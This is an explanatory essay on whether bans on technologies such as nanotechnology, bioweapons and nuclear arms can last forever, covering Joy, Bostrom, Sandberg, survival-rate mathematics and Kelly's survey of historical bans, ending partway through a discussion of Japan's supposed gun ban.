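# Can a ban on a technology be permanent, and what does delay buy?

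## What a technology ban is, and what "permanent" could mean

A technology ban is a law or treaty that prohibits researching, making, owning or using a technology. Governments have banned products as different as margarine and nerve gas, for reasons including public safety and protecting dairy farmers' incomes. Such bans raise the general questions of whether a ban could ever be permanent and what a society gains if the technology only arrives later.

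The debate took its modern form in April 2000, when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy wrote about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom). He thought these fields were more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction because people could work in them without a massive research facility, The Register reported in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). Their products might also copy themselves. Joy told Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that someone must set off the bombs a factory makes, whereas a self-replicating organism or machine spreads like influenza until it reaches some limit. He doubted that defences could keep up, since a defender would have to stop every engineered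 virus, including those nobody had seen before.

Joy concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Charles Piller quoted that line in the Los Angeles Times column *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*. Joy saw the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as a hopeful precedent, but Piller called it "a thin reed" because Iraq, the former Soviet Union and others had ignored the treaty's obligations or aided proliferation.

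Piller also read the essay more mildly than its wording suggests, as a plea to pause long enough to think. Joy gave some support to both readings; in the Walker interview he spoke of agreeing that there was no need to rush. But giving up a technology forever is a different proposal from taking longer over it, and evidence for one may not support the other. Two decades later, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas found Joy's account of the particular dangers partly out of date, but his underlying question still neglected, which was whether people could delay or relinquish a powerful technology if safety required it.

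### What a restriction covers, whom it binds and when it ends

Lawmakers can restrict a technology's research, production or use. Anders Sandberg collects many of the cases in *Differential Technology Development*. In 1996, the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, but private funders continued and some states provided their own money. Canada's prohibition of margarine, which lasted from 1886 to 1949, was a restriction on production, adopted largely at the urging of the dairy industry. In 1995, states agreed not to use laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle.

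Restrictions on development and possession fall between these. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed a guideline against developing machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave this example in *Promise and Peril* (2000), his reply to Joy. The Biological Weapons Convention restricts possession, and its members agreed to destroy their stockpiles. It allows defensive research, which Piller pointed out is almost the same work as offensive research.

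A restriction can suppress a different activity from the one lawmakers meant to stop. After decades of drug enforcement, production and use remain widespread, but scientific research on the drugs fell drastically, and research on psychedelics has only recently begun to recover. Sandberg's explanation is that researchers work in the open, depend on funding and prestige, and try to obey the law, while smugglers are already criminals.

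A single scientist may hold back from a technology. Kurzweil described relinquishment as something Joy both committed to personally and recommended to others. A firm may also hold back, as the seed company Monsanto did when it had to suspend research on sterile seeds during the protests against genetically modified crops, which John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recount in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). A state can decide for itself, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each did in abandoning "death dust", a radiological weapon. Many states can also bind themselves by treaty, though a treaty binds only those that join.

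All these are cases of restraint, in which someone able to develop a technology decides not to, or to do so later, whether or not a law requires it. Ability and desire both matter. Most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and the ban has held, but Sandberg attributes this to very low demand. The case is therefore weak evidence that a ban could hold against people who badly want the technology. Maas adds that the motives for abandoning a project are often hard to recover. Some governments feared the risks or respected a treaty, while others ran short of money, lost interest or fell to infighting.

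A ban has no planned end, while a moratorium, or pause, is meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). This means editing sperm, eggs or embryos to establish a pregnancy, so that descendants may inherit the changes. The three bodies repeated the call that November, after reports of commercial efforts to normalise the practice (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). These calls are not binding, and national authorities still decide for themselves.

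Joy's proposal is among the most demanding on all of these counts, and nearly every restriction described above is less demanding. It would stop inquiry itself, the earliest stage. It would have to bind everyone, because Joy feared what one person or one ordinary company might release. Read literally, it would also never end.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

It is easy to make a ban permanent on paper, meaning its text names no date or event at which it lapses.

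A ban can also be permanent in practice, meaning that people keep to it for centuries. Good drafting cannot guarantee this, because any ban has a yearly risk of ending, the chance that someone repeals, abandons or defeats it that year, and even a small yearly risk adds up over centuries. Some thinkers doubt that any ban could last so long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, for instance, is that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

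In the most ambitious sense, a ban is permanent if it removes the problem that prompted it. This happens when people stop wanting the technology, a substitute displaces it, or a defence makes it harmless. Petroleum products, for example, displaced whale oil without a ban. Once the problem is gone, a government could repeal the ban and little would change.

An old rule against bombing from the air is permanent on paper, but not in either of the other two senses. On 29 July 1899, at the first Hague Peace Conference, delegates agreed that for five years their countries would not drop bombs or other projectiles from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature", in the words of the ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years*. This moratorium on use expired in September 1905. In October 1907 a second conference renewed it until the close of a third, which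 never met, so a prohibition meant to be temporary became indefinite. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's record of the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) still lists its status as "In Force", with no termination date.

Air forces nevertheless bombed cities in both world wars. The declaration binds its parties only in a war among themselves, and it stops binding them once a non-party joins either side. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it; France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not, according to the history that the Swedish legal site lagen.nu reprints in *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. The same history attributes the reluctance to progress in aerial navigation between the two conferences and the great powers' growing wariness of giving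 it up as a weapon. Some delegates in 1907 wanted a permanent prohibition on bombardment from the air, but they obtained only the words "by whatever means" in an article against attacking undefended towns.

The declaration restricted only the use of aircraft, and engineers remained free to improve them throughout, so it could hardly have removed the underlying problem. A halt on use alone does not make a technology arrive later, and by the time the halt comes up for renewal, the parties may know much better what they would be giving up.

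### What the time is for

What a restriction achieves depends on how people use the time as well as how long it lasts. The 1899 moratorium ran its full term, but by the end governments were less willing to accept limits than at the start. A shorter halt could in principle achieve more if people used it to build a defence or agree on rules.

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly calls prohibitions "in effect postponements" but accepts that a postponement may be worth having. He notes that the Amish find such delay useful enough, and that other people hope a more desirable replacement will turn up in the meantime. But he also finds that bans meant to protect an existing trade often work in the short term and then make the eventual transition worse.

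Delay can therefore help even if no ban lasts, provided the technology arrives in a society better prepared for it. Sandberg suggests that vaccines could have come before long-range sea voyages, and that they would then have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. This is a guess, and it assumes that the vaccines would have reached the people of the Americas, which their existence elsewhere would not have ensured. Still, it shows how the same ships could have done far less harm if they had come after vaccines.

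Bostrom (2002) based a policy on this idea in *Existential Risks*. He thought it would be exceedingly difficult to make a ban completely watertight, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories, but that people could influence how fast and in what order technologies appear. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. This approach is usually called differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that raise it, so that protection arrives first.

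Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss imperfect bans. Locks on a house are worth fitting even though they won't stop a determined burglar. How well the comparison holds depends on how much harm a single breach would do. Bostrom allowed that leaky regulation might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, whereas a single release of a destructive self-replicating machine could end humanity. Nielsen also questions which technologies count as protective. A missile shield looks defensive but might make its owner readier to strike first, so people could spend a delay building the wrong protection.

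Joy himself mostly wanted to give institutions time. He told Walker that society lacked the mechanisms for deciding such matters together, and that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture. The figure is rhetorical, since Joy offered no measurement to support it. But if technology does outpace culture, a delay would have to slow the technology while institutions keep working.

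South Africa recently tried something like this on a small scale. In 2025 its National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew a section on heritable genome editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, legal scholars, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. In October 2026 a national dialogue in Pretoria began a wider consultation on whether to allow the practice (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026). Consulting before a technology is in use happens while it is easy to steer but its effects are unknown. By the time they are known, the technology is hard to change, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma.

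Brown and Duguid thought Joy had overlooked existing social checks on technology. In the late 1990s, genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Then European regulators, Indian protesters and wary shoppers slowed them. Aventis made less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions. On this view, society adjusts as a technology spreads, so nobody has to halt it in advance. The example fits products that need farmers and buyers at every step, but is less reassuring about something that spreads by itself.

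### What delay costs

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research had stopped because someone might one day misuse it. He also argued that abandoning whole fields would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. But he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight Institute's guideline. He said that he and Joy differed over how broad a relinquishment was feasible and desirable.

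The benefits lost to a restriction grow with its breadth and length, so a narrow one on self-copying machines would deprive patients of little. Displacement depends on who can continue the work elsewhere. When the US government withdrew its support for embryo research, the work moved to private funders and state programmes, not to terrorists. The most dangerous people can take over a field only if they can develop the technology in secret, and Sandberg finds that bans work better when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure.

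A government that stays outside a treaty can develop the banned technology openly. Maas describes the common fear that if some developers hold back, they will leave the technology to less scrupulous ones. In 2002, Bostrom asked how much safer national bans would make a majority of countries if the rest continued. For the extreme case, in which one holdout could destroy everyone, his answer was persuasion first, then pressure, and a preemptive attack as a last resort.

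## Arguments from principle about whether a ban can last forever

Even if every country were persuaded to join a ban, the ban would still have to outlast the governments that agreed to it. Some writers doubt that any ban on an important technology could last indefinitely, and they argue more from general principles about research, motives and probability than from the record of past bans.

### The technological completion conjecture

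*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) set out the best-known principle of this kind, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability technology could give them, if research does not "effectively cease". It concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular machines, so blocking one design would not refute it if another design provided the same capability.

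Bostrom expects even neglected capabilities to arrive in the end. Researchers may reach them by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to sand poured into a large but finite box. Where people pour determines where the piles build up first, but the sand eventually fills the whole box if they keep pouring.

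He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or people might never develop something they could have developed, although research in general continues. A permanent ban that worked would be an example of the second. So the conjecture cannot by itself prove that bans fail, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that no ban on developing an important capability holds forever. The argument that bans fail has to rest on the reasons for accepting the conjecture, mainly the claim that progress elsewhere keeps making the banned technology easier to develop.

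Even if Bostrom is right, a ban only on using a technology could last forever, because, as he points out, having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture also has no dates, so a ban that held for five hundred years before failing would be consistent with it, and would matter a great deal to the people who lived in those centuries.

Sandberg argues that the conjecture is false if taken strictly. A civilisation has finite time and resources, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. But he finds this objection uninteresting. He cares more about whether an advanced civilisation could acquire a significant capability if it needed or wanted to, and the people who want it may be a small group or even one person. His examples are ideas that took a long time to realise. Leonardo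 da Vinci imagined flight with an airscrew centuries before the helicopter. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Sandberg picked ideas that people did eventually realise. Ideas that came to nothing are harder to collect. Babbage's machine even counts against the conjecture, since it went unbuilt for more than a century and a half without any ban, although Sandberg notes that engineers could probably have built it with the tolerances of Babbage's day. On Sandberg's reading this is no objection, because people could have had the machine if they had wanted it enough. But the same reading makes the conjecture less threatening to bans, because a society might be able to build a forbidden device within a few years and still never do so.

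Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks that people will never discover most technologies, probably including many powerful ones, because the space of possible designs is too large to search with any amount of intelligence or computing power. This argument is about designs, whereas Bostrom's conjecture is about basic capabilities, and many designs may provide the same capability. The two views conflict only if some important capabilities depend on a design that is very hard to find, and nobody knows whether any do. Nielsen's argument offers little reassurance about most bans, because lawmakers mostly want to ban things that people already have some idea how to build.

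Another objection comes from path dependence, the idea that early choices shape which technologies people can or want to develop later. According to Sandberg, the first technology to arrive may attract most of the investment, set the standard that rivals must meet and influence the regulations they face. If so, an early ban could steer money and talent into an alternative, which might improve until few people wanted the banned technology. Sandberg calls the conjecture "in a sense a denial" of path dependence. He accepts that early choices matter for a time, and notes that scholars have mostly studied them over relatively short spans of history. A few centuries of evidence cannot show whether the effects of early choices eventually disappear.

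Bostrom considered whether humanity might decide to stop technological development in general beyond a certain level. He said anyone predicting such a halt would have to explain how enough people would become unwilling to continue, how their decision would bind every country and underground movement, and how it would last for tens of thousands of years. He added that whatever achieved this, such as global surveillance or technology for changing people's motives, might transform human life as much as the abandoned technologies would have. A ban on one technology needs far less unwillingness than a halt to all of them, but the same questions about reach and duration apply.

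### Why forbidding something does not settle the matter

A ban forbids an act, but people still know how to do it or can find out, and some still want to. Meanwhile, the act usually gets cheaper.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* illustrates the difficulty of keeping a dangerous discovery secret with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and some glass would have been enough to make one. Szilard would want to keep this quiet, but he would have to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and that would spread the secret.

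Suppose he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities would close their physics departments, and some of the expelled students would guess the reason. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret, a careless employee might reveal it, and foreign scientists would discover it independently. Governments would then have to confiscate glass and batteries, and Bostrom expects that attackers would still destroy many cities.

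Bostrom chose the ingredients to make the case hopeless, so the story doesn't show how a typical ban would fare. It does show how much the real restrictions on nuclear weapons depend on physics. Only nine states have such weapons, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties and anti-proliferation efforts, but those efforts were easier because the materials are scarce and expensive.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapons designers stop work and train no successors, nuclear weapons will have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. The argument relies on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or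 symbols and stored in documents. Tacit knowledge has not been formulated and perhaps cannot be, so it passes mostly from person to person. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, Bostrom's later claim that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent" is only partly true.

The pair told readers of The Independent that the first bomb-makers had badly underestimated the practical work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had not foreseen.

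Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California asked three physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified material. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that they succeeded. But the work at Los Alamos suggests that much of the difficulty lies in turning a design into a working weapon. Jonathan Schell, who wrote about nuclear disarmament, held that nobody can erase the knowledge of nuclear weapons from the world. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* includes a passage in which Christopher Ford allows that this may be so, but thinks a former nuclear power would find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence.

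Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes a position between these. To keep a nuclear arsenal, governments have to fund it, modernise its sites, train recruits and win over politicians. If they stop, the system breaks down and becomes harder to rebuild. Ritchie therefore treats irreversibility as a spectrum, from disarmament that a state could easily undo to disarmament that it could undo only with great effort and expense. He accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, because a state that wanted the weapons back regardless of time and expense could probably get them. He calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear-armed state has yet disarmed. If he is right, a ban can erode knowledge, but only by stopping the work itself, and a ban on use lets weapons designers keep working.

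A ban becomes harder to maintain as the banned technology becomes cheaper and easier to develop. Sandberg observes that achieving technological ends has generally become easier and more widespread over time. Much of this comes from research that no ban covers. Better computers, instruments and materials help forbidden projects as well as permitted ones, so breaking a ban can become easier even while everybody obeys it. Bostrom gives the example of uranium enrichment, where any method that used less energy or a smaller plant would weaken an important barrier to proliferation. He would discourage such research because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for this. To keep a ban as strong as it was, lawmakers must either enforce it harder or extend it to neighbouring research, which means giving up more benefits.

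Lower costs also mean that more people can afford the technology. Bostrom notes that if many people can each take some step independently, the chance that at least one of them will take it approaches certainty as their number grows. If each person has a 1% chance of breaking a ban in a given decade, the chance of at least one breach in that decade is about 10% with ten people and about 95% with three hundred.

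Governments change as well. A ban without an end date stays in force until somebody acts to repeal it, but every new government must decide again whether to pay for inspectors, prosecute offenders and resist the firms or generals who want the technology. Opponents may need to win only once, because by the time the ban's supporters return to power, too many people may depend on the technology for the ban to be restored.

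### How the yearly risk adds up

Whether a ban must eventually end depends on how its yearly risk of ending changes over time, so none of this proves that every ban must end. The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates for any real ban.

Call the yearly risk at time *t* h(t). The chance that the ban is still in force at time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The chance that a ban survives a given period is the exponential of minus the total risk over that period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same formula for the chance that civilisation avoids a catastrophe. A ban has a chance of lasting forever only if the total risk over all future time is finite.

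If the risk of the ban ending stays at 2% a year, the yearly risks add up to 1 over 50 years, and the ban's chance of lasting that long is exp(−1), or 37%. Its chance of lasting 100 years is 14%, and over longer periods the chance keeps falling towards zero.

If the yearly risk that a ban ends starts at 2% but shrinks by 5% each year, the risks over all time add up to 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the chance that the ban never ends is exp(−0.4), about 67%. Nearly all of the risk falls in the first century.

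A shrinking risk is not always enough, however. A risk of 1/(50+t) also starts at 2%, and it halves in the first 50 years. But the total risk over time grows without limit, so the chance of survival, 50/(50+t), still goes to zero.

| How the yearly risk changes | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 37% | 14% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Starts at 2%, falls as 1/(50+t) | 50% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
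| Starts at 2%, shrinks 5% a year | 69% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Starts at 0.1%, grows 5% a year | 80% | 5% | about 0% | 0% |

Whether a ban must eventually end depends on how its risk of ending changes over time. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) studied things that either persist or end for good, from computer files to civilisations, and found "no mathematical objection" to indefinite survival, provided the risk shrinks fast enough. He measures such cases in "years at risk". If the risk shrinks by 5% a year, all of future time carries only as much risk as 20 years at the starting rate. Bans fit his assumptions imperfectly, since a government can sometimes reinstate a ban that has lapsed.

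The favourable result also depends on the risk shrinking quickly. If the risk shrinks by 1% a year instead of 5%, the chance that the ban never ends drops from 67% to 14%. Any part of the risk that never shrinks will eventually end the ban. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet hitting the planet. For a ban, it might be a world war or the collapse of the government enforcing it. A fixed risk of one in a thousand a year would halve the ban's chance of surviving about every 700 years, whatever else improved.

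A ban's future risk of ending might be estimated from its age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that something which has lasted a given time has an even chance of lasting at least that long again. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* applies the rule to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, and gives it a one-in-two chance of lasting at least another 123 years and a one-in-five chance of lasting at least another 492. Under this rule, the risk of ending in any year is one divided by the age that year, so a ban that is already 50 years old has the 1/(50+t) risk used in the example.

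The same paper points out that the rule works badly for things like a human life, in which a long period of low risk comes before a steep rise. Bans could easily follow that pattern. While a technology is out of reach, people give up little by banning it and the ban is easy to keep, but it becomes harder to keep once the technology is practical. In the table's last row, the risk starts at only 0.1% but grows by 5% a year. Such a ban would probably last 50 years but almost certainly not 100, so its early survival would be little evidence that it would last. Counts of past bans, such as Kelly's, may give some idea of which pattern is more common.

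### What could make the risk shrink

Eubanks suggests keeping spare copies. If a hard drive has a 50% chance of failing each year, and its owner adds another drive every year and replaces any that fail, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. A treaty, national laws, export controls and professional codes might back one another up in a similar way. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and a single war could weaken all these restrictions at once. Unlike extra restrictions, each additional country able to breach a ban makes failure more likely if one breach is enough to defeat it.

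A substitute removes much of the motive for breaking a ban. File sharing remains viable despite heavy prosecution around the world, but Sandberg reports that innovation in it seems to have slowed since cheap, convenient streaming arrived. Customers who prefer the substitute don't need to be policed, but only as long as it stays more attractive.

Demand can also disappear without one. Teller once urged the use of hydrogen bombs to melt Arctic ice, and Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* cites this as an idea people abandoned without having to forget it. In other cases, low demand may only reflect the state of the technology. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Its members have given up little so far because, as Sandberg notes, militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. If someone makes it work,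 the convention will be much harder to keep.

In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when people can afford to stop a technology from causing unacceptable damage. A ban would only need to last until then. But he doubts that every dangerous technology has a defence, and suggests that nuclear weapons may not have one. Without a defence, the ban or something equally strict would have to continue indefinitely.

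A settled taboo makes people less willing to break a ban. The treaty on biological weapons has no enforcement body, yet Sandberg thinks that the strong taboo and general political agreement are reducing proliferation, "at least for now". Such a taboo might grow stronger with age, because fewer people would have a career or a business that depended on ending it. It would still not deter everyone. Sandberg expects any large group to contain outliers, and a few are enough if one person could use the technology to cause a disaster.

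Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest a more general reason why risk might fall. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they become willing to sacrifice more for safety, which can include banning risky methods of production. In their model, a single planner makes this choice for everyone. A government losing a war or a firm close to bankruptcy may choose differently, however rich the world has become.

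### Monitoring everyone, and the objections to it

Some technologies might have no substitute or defence, and a taboo might not be enough. Bostrom considers this possibility in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

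Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He does not think giving up technology is an adequate answer. Stopping all technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and he considers the resulting stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. He does favour holding back especially dangerous lines of work, but mainly to gain time. Changing people's motives would not help much either. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because even a few of them would be enough if they had a sufficiently destructive technology.

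That leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance. The most extreme policing Bostrom describes is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. They would have to build the system in advance, even if they kept it on standby, because a dangerous discovery might spread within days.

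Monitoring on this scale could reduce the yearly risk that someone breaks a ban, and it might keep doing so as the forbidden technology became cheaper, if surveillance improved faster. But the ban would last only as long as the monitoring did. Governments fall, and officers make mistakes or take bribes. If such failures have even a small fixed chance of happening each year, the ban will end eventually.

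Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival state left to show that things could be better. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis, and that designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used the system. He does not claim to have shown that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

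In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to the idea of protecting "humanity" as though it had a single interest. Someone has to decide what threatens humanity and which emergency measures to allow, and Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would make these decisions within existing hierarchies between countries. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against extreme dangers do more harm than good.

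Surveillance might increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of such people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel cannot show how often repression has this result, but any radicalisation that repression causes would offset some of the protection that policing provides.

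Ćirković would rather map the possible technologies in advance, identify the dangerous ones and leave them undeveloped. He compares this to how a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part in detail. Such a map could allow narrow bans where Bostrom sees a need for general surveillance. It would also help anyone looking for a dangerous technology to build, so the mapmakers would face something like Szilard's dilemma over how much to tell people.

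Other critics question whether the world is vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that capabilities making catastrophe nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even with today's weak policing and governance. He held the friendly view implicitly for most of his life and has come to doubt it. But he notes that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even if an invention destroyed civilisation, that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable.

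Nielsen is extremely wary of a surveillance state, but he asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats and protects liberty at least as well as present arrangements do. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly begun to try the obvious improvements. The idea is still a research question, without a working design.

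For the near term, Bostrom suggests more modest steps. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories and track important materials and equipment. A few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that fewer people would own the machines that make it. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers and might protect people only temporarily. They let inspectors concentrate on particular workplaces instead of whole populations, but only while the technology needs special equipment or materials, and falling costs tend to remove that need.

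## Counts of past bans and how long they lasted

A good record of past bans could show whether bans tend to become more or less likely to end in a given year as they age. Kevin Kelly tried to compile such a record for his essay on The Technium. He looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last thousand years and found about 40.

### Kelly's survey

Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, counts an official injunction against a specific technology if a culture, religious group or nation imposed it. He leaves out bans by individuals and small localities, and technologies that people simply ignored.

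The longest bans he names are Japan's ban on guns, Ming China's ban on exploration ships, which he says lasted three centuries, and a ban on silk reeling in Italy, which he says lasted two centuries. Few others lasted nearly as long. The guild of French scribes, for instance, blocked printing in Paris for only 20 years.

When Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, the later bans were shorter. He thinks this is because technologies now replace one another faster and can lose their popularity within a few years, which leaves a ban less time to run. He also finds that bans tend to move a technology elsewhere. In 1299, officials in Florence forbade bankers to keep accounts in Arabic numerals, but the rest of Italy eagerly adopted them. When he wrote the book, the area planted with genetically modified crops was growing by 9% a year worldwide, although some countries prohibited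 them.

This is why he thinks prohibitions only postpone technologies. He allows one possible exception, the reduction of the world's nuclear weapons from a peak of 65,000 in 1986 to 20,000, though he notes that more countries were becoming able to make them.

Some of this evidence is less damaging to bans than Kelly suggests. He observes that most bans last little longer than the time an accepted technology takes to become obsolete. But if people would have dropped an invention after 30 years anyway, a 30-year ban kept it out for its whole useful life. He also judges national bans by what happened worldwide. A country that wants no genetically modified crops in its own fields hasn't failed because farmers elsewhere plant more of them. The worldwide standard is the right one for the dangers Bill Joy feared, because a single release anywhere could harm everyone.

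The total of 40 depends heavily on how one counts. Counting each country's ban separately would give dozens of cases for human reproductive cloning alone, so Kelly must have either grouped such bans together or missed many of them.

### Why a chart of ended bans makes bans look short

Kelly's chart includes only prohibitions that have ended, so it cannot show a permanent ban, even if one exists, and it makes bans in general look shorter than they are.

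Suppose lawmakers adopted ten bans 60 years ago. Five ended, after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and the other five are still in force. A chart like Kelly's would show only the ended bans, which lasted 30 years on average, but the other five have already lasted twice as long. The ten bans have been in force for a combined 450 years, 150 for those that ended and 300 for those that remain. That is one ending for every 90 years in force, which suggests that bans last about 90 years on average.

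This calculation assumes that a ban's yearly risk of ending stays constant. The same data could help test that assumption, because a researcher could compare the risk for bans of different ages. In the example, one of ten bans ended in the first decade, one of the remaining six in the fifth, and none of the remaining five in the sixth. Ten bans are far too few to show a trend, but a few hundred might be enough.

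Leaving out unfinished bans can also produce the trend toward shorter bans that Kelly reports. A ban that began 50 years ago can appear on his chart only if it lasted 50 years or less, while one that began 600 years ago could have lasted for centuries and still appear. The table shows what a researcher would find if every ban in history had a 1% chance of ending each year, and so lasted 100 years on average.

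| Ban began | Share still in force, so missing from the chart | Average length of those that have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 600 years ago | under 1% | 99 years |
| 200 years ago | 14% | 69 years |
| 100 years ago | 37% | 42 years |
| 50 years ago | 61% | 23 years |

The recent bans look less than a quarter as long as the old ones, although nothing about them has changed. Real bans may still have become shorter, but Kelly's chart is weak evidence for it. Missing records probably add to the effect, because a medieval ban that lasted three years is less likely to have left a trace than one that lasted a century.

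### What historians make of the famous cases

A ban can also stay on the books with little or no effect. The Second Lateran Council banned the crossbow in 1139, and Kelly says the ban lasted 50 years. But he also quotes the historian David Bachrach, who found that bans on the crossbow were "not at all effective" and that it remained the dominant hand-held missile weapon.

The Japanese case is much more doubtful. Kelly puts the length of the gun ban at a century in his essay, 200 years in The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* and three centuries in his book. English-language accounts mostly rely on a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who argued that Japan became almost free of guns after 1637. Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject this claim.

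In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over weapons, including firearms, but the order was mainly about who could carry swords, which marked out the warrior class. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the domain's warriors had 200.

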